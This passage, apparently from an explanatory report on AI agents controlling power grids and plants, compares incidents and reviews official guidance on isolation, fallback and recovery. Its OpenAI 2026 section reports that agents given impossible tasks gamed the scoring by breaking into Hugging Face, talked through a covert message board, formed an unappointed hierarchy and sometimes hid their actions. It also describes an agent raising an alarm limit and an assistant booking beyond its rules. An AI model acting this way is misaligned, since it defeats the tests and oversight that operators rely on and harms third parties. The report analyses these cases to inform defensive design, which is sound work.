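The operator of this fleet could keep nearly all its cars moving by adding at least 15 assistants or by reducing requests by 60%. Waymo changed its software to reduce the need for requests. The update gives cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive, and Future Transport-News says this lets them decide more independently. This avoids some of the waiting but removes a human check at junctions where the traffic lights have failed.

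Waymo ended the disruption by telling its cars to pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in waves. This was a form of graceful degradation, but it came after harm had occurred. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reporting on a later city hearing, says at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Reserving some assistants for that hotline would have kept routine requests from delaying urgent ones.

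A grid with many agents could overload its operators in the same way. In the transformer example, approving and carrying out one switching plan takes five minutes. If a cold evening overloads 30 transformers at once, one operator handling the plans in turn would finish the last one after two and a half hours. The orchestrator could reduce the delay by grouping similar requests and putting the most urgent first, but some transformers would still need a safe local response in the meantime.

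### OpenAI, 2026: agents with their own message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in tests of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI usually intends to keep its agents isolated from each other, though in some tests it lets them communicate through channels designed for this. The agents in these tests were supposed to be isolated, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages. Some of them noticed traces of each other's activity there and began to use the service as a message board.

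According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

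The test had given many of these agents impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

One agent took on much of the role of an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed one. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also adopted shared terms for stopping work, objecting to it and claiming responsibility for it. The group therefore had both a hierarchy and direct exchanges between peers, although OpenAI had designed neither.

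Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and that staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

It is less clear what ended the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but METR could not establish why so many ended together. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out plans for stricter network protection, more monitoring and a central incident response process.

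In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, an agent had also successfully disguised part of what it did, always on a small scale. After an accident in a plant, investigators would need at least one log that the agents cannot alter, such as the PLC's own record of the commands it received.

This is the only one of the five incidents that involved language-model agents, but a grid team would work under very different conditions. OpenAI's agents were trying to break into software, and one of the models was unusually persistent. Agents in a control room would still share databases, maintenance logs and job queues, however, and any two agents that can read from and write to the same place can exchange messages there without the orchestrator's knowledge. The orchestrator might then approve two plans as independent when the agents behind them had already agreed to use the same battery.

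An agent in a control room can also face an impossible task, such as relieving an overload when no permitted action will do so. It needs a way to report this without scoring worse than if it had hidden the problem.

### Comparing the five incidents

| Incident | Trigger | Shared cause | Time available to respond | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Lines touched trees while alarms and state estimation were out of order | Poor tree trimming along several lines | About an hour after the first of the three major lines failed | Operators restarted the grid over up to four days |
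| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Generators disconnected at high voltage | Many plants with fixed power factors, and little room below the disconnection voltage | Two hours of unstable voltage, then 24 seconds | Operators restarted the grid in 12 to 16 hours |
| Erith, 2021 | Robots collided, according to Ocado | Not established | Long enough for 800 staff to leave | Sprinklers and firefighters; the site reopened two days later |
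| San Francisco, 2025 | A power cut turned off traffic lights | The same confirmation rule in every car | Little for an ambulance, more for a parked car | Cars pulled over and returned to depots in waves |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents with impossible tasks found a way to communicate | Faulty test tasks and a shared software service | Two weeks after the first alert | Many runs ended; Hugging Face revoked credentials |

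More time did not always help. FirstEnergy had an hour and OpenAI had two weeks, but the people in charge did not realise how serious the problem was. In Spain, the operators had already acted on the unstable voltage, but part of their equipment was too slow to use. Faster agents could help with slow switching, but they would do little for an organisation that receives a warning and decides to carry on.

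The shared causes were also mostly ordinary. Trees, a power cut and a setting common to many plants each caused a common-mode failure without any AI error. Using different language models for the agents would not have removed any of these causes.

### What accident reports cannot measure

Accident reports cannot give a failure rate because they cover only the occasions when something went wrong. No one investigates when, for example, an operator cuts load in time after a phone call from a neighbour. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are a count of successes, but calculating a failure rate from them would also require the number of cars that stopped and how long each one waited.

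The reports are also poor evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The Ohio investigators had a detailed grid model, yet they wrote in one chapter that cutting 1,500 MW "could have" averted the blackout and in another only that it "might have". By the time they published, their model had reproduced the cascade only up to 16:10:40, before most of the affected area lost power. They also simulated special equipment to split the grid during such a collapse and concluded that it would not have worked that day.

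The other cases have weaker comparisons. Nobody knows how many crashes Waymo's confirmation checks prevented during the power cut, so the delays can't be weighed against the crashes avoided. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the investigation did not include checking the report's claims.

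Investigators also depend on the companies involved for data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, and that some was still missing when the panel published its first report. METR had over a thousand very long records and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

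A simulator could help show whether a team of agents would have done better in Ohio. Researchers could replay the afternoon with the same line failures and conflicting limits, freeze the alarms without telling the orchestrator, and see whether it cuts the 1,500 MW of load before 16:05:57. They would also need to simulate many ordinary afternoons to count how often the orchestrator cuts off customers needlessly.

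## Official guidance on isolation, manual fallback and recovery

Operators preparing for such accidents can turn to government guidance, which has dealt directly with AI in physical systems since December 2025. The guidance is the expert judgement of agencies that help with incidents companies may never make public, but these agencies rarely give the evidence behind a recommendation. Most of their advice is voluntary.

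### Which AI belongs at which level

The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partner agencies give examples of AI for each level of a plant:

| Level | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | None directly; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
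| 2: local supervision | Models that find early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes, often with data exported from the plant |

These are examples, so the principles do not forbid a language-model orchestrator at level 3. But the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies cite no failure rates, but the poor results of language models without a solver in the grid simulations are consistent with this advice. A language model could still draft the plan for the overloaded transformer, as long as the relay's settings don't depend on it.

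The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. The year of operation at Yokkaichi suggests that a narrow learned controller backed by interlocks can sometimes operate without constant human approval.

The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the thresholds for doing so in advance, and add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. That works for an agent that only gives advice, because a person can enter its recommendation by hand. But an orchestrator that commands a battery needs a connection into the plant, which the operator has to defend.

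### Agents with their own identities

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, concentrates on language-model agents in office IT. It refers readers to the December principles for industrial systems. Its five categories of risk apply to the transformer's agents too:

| Risk | How it could affect the transformer |
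|---|---|
| Privilege | The forecasting agent can also operate switches, which its job does not require |
| Design and configuration | The system checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent told to reduce overload alarms raises the alarm limit |
| Structural | One agent's false report spreads into every other agent's plan |
| Accountability | Three agents shape a command, and nobody can tell which one got it wrong |

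The guidance illustrates these risks with invented scenarios, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later pointed to a real case of the behaviour risk. According to ABC News, an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Nobody was in danger, but an agent that controlled a switch and pursued its goal in the same way could cut off a customer.

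The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing any agent that is not on an approved list. Separate keys also let the operator cut off one bad agent, such as the battery agent, without stopping the others. If three agents shared one password, cancelling it would stop all three.

An agent's credentials should also expire when its job is done. The switching agent could receive permission to operate two switches for ten minutes. An intruder who stole that permission an hour later could not use it. But expiry does not help if false text deceives the agent while its permission is valid. The database agent in *OMNI-LEAK* misused access that was legitimate at the time.

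Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, has better experimental support, including the kitchen robot experiment. The agencies add that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions in advance. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, never the agent. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve them. This adds little protection if the agents run on similar models, because such models tend to make many of the same errors.

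Another recommendation is that an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. This is a sensible default for an agent that edits customer records. But if an agent stops while a transformer is overloaded, the overload continues, so the stop has to trigger another controller.

The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, no language-model agent should send switching commands to a grid yet. The agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are still immature, and that the gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The restriction is reasonable while that evidence is missing, and better tests could justify relaxing it.

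### Security that does not lock operators out

"Zero trust" security means trusting no user or device merely because it is already inside the network, and assuming that an intruder is inside too. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US departments and agencies, adapts this idea to industrial equipment. It does not cover AI agents, but much of its advice also applies to them.

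A refused login in a plant can keep an operator from closing a valve, so the guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends "break-glass" accounts, which staff use only when normal access fails. These accounts should work only for a short time and leave a detailed record of their use. For a similar reason, the guide often recommends digitally signed messages over encrypted ones. If equipment can still read a signed message after a certificate expires, operations need not stop.

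This advice can conflict with the guidance on agents, which recommends that a central service verify every request. Suppose the transformer's agents receive permissions that last ten minutes, and the link to that service fails. Every agent then loses access to the battery and the switches within ten minutes. This does little harm if the battery's own controller then follows a fixed rule, but otherwise the security measure itself causes a failure. The central check also adds delay before each command, which counts towards the stability limit. An operator can test for both problems by cutting the link during a quiet hour.

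### When a person cannot take over in time

Human approval can stop a wrong command, but it does not help when commands stop arriving. Suppose the battery agent crashes during a severe overload, and the process stays safe unattended for only 4 minutes. The alarm takes 1 minute to reach the operator, who then needs 10 minutes to understand the situation and take control.

| Minutes after the crash | Event |
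|---|---|
| 0 | The battery agent stops |
| 1 | The operator receives the alarm |
| 4 | The relay disconnects the transformer |
| 11 | The operator is ready to take control |

The operator is 7 minutes late. An instant alarm would save only one of those minutes, and a more attentive operator would still need most of the rest. In general, a person can serve as the fallback only if

detection time + takeover time < safe unattended time

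Here the left side is 11 minutes and the right side is 4, so human oversight alone is not a fallback.

An automatic backup controller can cover the time until operators take over. If the excess is 60 kW and a fixed rule takes over the battery after one minute, the battery has to cover the excess for 10 minutes, which takes 10 kWh. The orchestrator must therefore always keep that 10 kWh in reserve. If operators sometimes need 20 minutes, the reserve has to be 20 kWh.

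The operator could also limit how heavily the agents load the transformer, so that it can last at least 11 minutes unattended. This uses less of its capacity every day but allows more time in an emergency. In either case, the operator should measure the takeover time in unannounced drills, some at night, because people who expect an alarm will respond faster than usual.

### Skills that fade

Even ten minutes may be optimistic if the operator has not run the process by hand for two years. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose manual skills and miss problems that the AI misses, but they cite no studies.

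Research on other kinds of automation supports the warning. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. She also noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator taking over from a failed agent has no time to do.

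Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If grid operators are similar, drills that only practise operating switches would miss the more fragile skill of working out the state of the grid from incomplete or false readings.

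The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. They also expect that keeping people in the loop will maintain their skills. This probably depends on what those people do. An operator gets practice at planning by working out a plan before seeing the agent's, but gets little from approving forty of the agent's plans a shift.

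### Weeks or months in isolation

Operators may have to decide whether to disconnect a plant from the office network when an intruder is already in that network. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA launched its own CI Fortify initiative in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the initiative calls for plans to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months".

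According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume when planning that telecommunications, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that intruders may have some access to the plant's control network. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* adds that vendor support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools may all be unavailable at once.

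An orchestrator that calls a language model in the cloud would therefore stop working as soon as isolation began. The operator could keep a smaller model on site or go back to fixed rules and phone calls. A learned controller installed in the plant could keep running, but its supplier could not retrain it remotely when the season changed. The forecasting agent would lose its weather data even if its software still ran.

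SecurityWeek describes CISA's goal for isolation as avoiding a complete shutdown and sustaining essential services, rather than maintaining full service. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* explains that operators have to identify their critical customers, including military sites and lifeline services, and set a service target for them. On the performance curve, this means they have to choose the minimum before the disturbance starts. For the transformer's neighbourhood, this might mean supplying the water pumps continuously and the car chargers only at night.

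The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolation will break business processes and that staff will have to handle manually whatever used to cross the boundary automatically. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns in its *Critical infrastructure resilience escalated threat navigation initiative* that isolation can also affect other locations. A utility that disconnects from its regional coordinator, for example, may deprive its neighbours of the line data they need. The Canadian agency wants organisations to define in advance what triggers isolation and who may order it. Advance decisions matter because an AI-assisted intruder can cross a plant's network before managers have time to meet.

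The Australian guidance cites the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack to show how office and plant systems depend on each other. After a breach of its office network, the company shut down 8,850 km of fuel pipeline as a precaution, which led to a week of shortages on the US East Coast. A tested way to run the pipeline in isolation might have avoided some of the disruption, but the case is not evidence that a company can run a pipeline that way for three months.

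There is little direct evidence for such long periods. In the water-tank experiment by Januário and colleagues, the local controllers had to operate alone for only 100 seconds. Three months is nearly 80,000 times as long, enough for targets to become outdated, sensors to drift and staff to tire. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* quotes one sceptic who doubts that many companies will pay to be able to disconnect smoothly. It also quotes Duncan Greatwood of Xage Security, who says isolation is not enough without control inside the environment. Xage sells products that provide such control, but he is right that disconnecting a network does not remove an intruder already inside it.

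The National CIO Review's *CISA Launches CI Fortify to Strengthen National Infrastructure Security* reports that CISA plans to keep assessing how ready operators are to isolate and recover. Publishing results such as how long each plant ran in isolation and which service failed first would help operators more than further general advice.

### Recovering from a compromised agent

Suppose a false maintenance note in the shared memory has convinced the battery agent that it should charge the battery every evening. Together, the guides suggest a recovery in six steps:

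1. **Detect.** The transformer's meter shows the load rising while the agent reports that the battery is discharging. The alert comes from the meter, so it does not depend on the agent's honesty.
2. **Isolate.** The operator cancels the agent's credentials and blocks its connection to the battery. The other agents may no longer read the shared memory.
3. **Hand over.** The battery's controller switches to its fixed rule and starts to discharge.
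4. **Verify the physical state.** A technician reads the battery's charge and the switch positions on the equipment itself, because the control-room screens may contain the same false data.
5. **Restore.** Engineers reinstall the agent's software, instructions, permissions and data from copies they know to be good.
6. **Return authority in stages.** The agent first only gives advice, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone within limits.

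The second and third steps have to happen almost together. If the operator cuts off the agent before the fixed rule is ready, the battery may keep following the last command, which was to charge. CISA's zero-trust guide also notes that abrupt network isolation can itself cause a safety incident. It recommends that security staff work out with the plant's operators how long each function can run without its connections.

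Operators also have to decide whether to keep the process running. The guide suggests that shutting down can be right after an intrusion into the safety network, since it limits the damage to financial loss. If the compromised device is a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant can probably continue. Grid operators need a much stronger reason to shut down, because a grid shutdown is itself a failure.

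Restoring from a backup may not remove the false note. If the note entered the memory ten days ago and the operator keeps daily backups for a week, every backup contains it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping tested backups offline and planning for cases where the normal ones are no longer trustworthy. For an agent's memory, the safest option may be to start with an empty one, even though some useful records will be lost.

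For restoring a controller, the zero-trust guide lists its logic, start-up values, and input and output connections, along with printed engineering documents and licensed software that staff can use on site. It advises a full backup before and after every configuration change. If a language model is hosted by its supplier, the operator can record its version but cannot back up the model itself. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the restored agent will run on a different one and will need to be tested again.

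The agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures, but they do not specify how much success justifies an increase. As in simulations, an unbroken run of successes is weak evidence about rare failures. Engineers could learn more in the same time by replaying old overloads, including the one the agent mishandled.

The zero-trust guide recommends reviewing response plans at least quarterly and testing them at least yearly. For a team of agents, it would also make sense to test after each change of model, since earlier test results may not show how the new agent behaves when it loses its connection.

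### Binding rules

Some rules are mandatory, though few of them mention AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the large power plants, transmission lines and control centres that make up the bulk grid, and the US regulator FERC approves them. Energy Central points out that these standards neither permit nor forbid AI, because nearly all of them predate generative AI. A utility that adds an AI agent therefore has to work out how rules about people, computers and access apply to the agent.

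In March 2026, FERC approved *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), a stricter standard for smaller systems, which the rules class as "low impact". It adds controls such as authenticating remote users. FERC (2026) aims to reduce the risk from a coordinated attack on many such systems. An orchestrator could create the same danger by mistake. If it controls 200 batteries of 5 MW each, no single battery matters much, but one wrong command to all of them moves 1,000 MW. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that NERC's January 2026 review found the grid increasingly dependent on low-impact systems, including some inverter-based power sources. The transformer that feeds 200 homes belongs to a local distribution network, which these standards mostly do not cover.

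The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with the duties for high-risk systems among the last. The high-risk class includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act will require such systems to keep logs and to let people oversee and stop them. An agent that only lowers the cost of charging a battery may fall outside this class, even though a wrong setpoint from it could overload a transformer.
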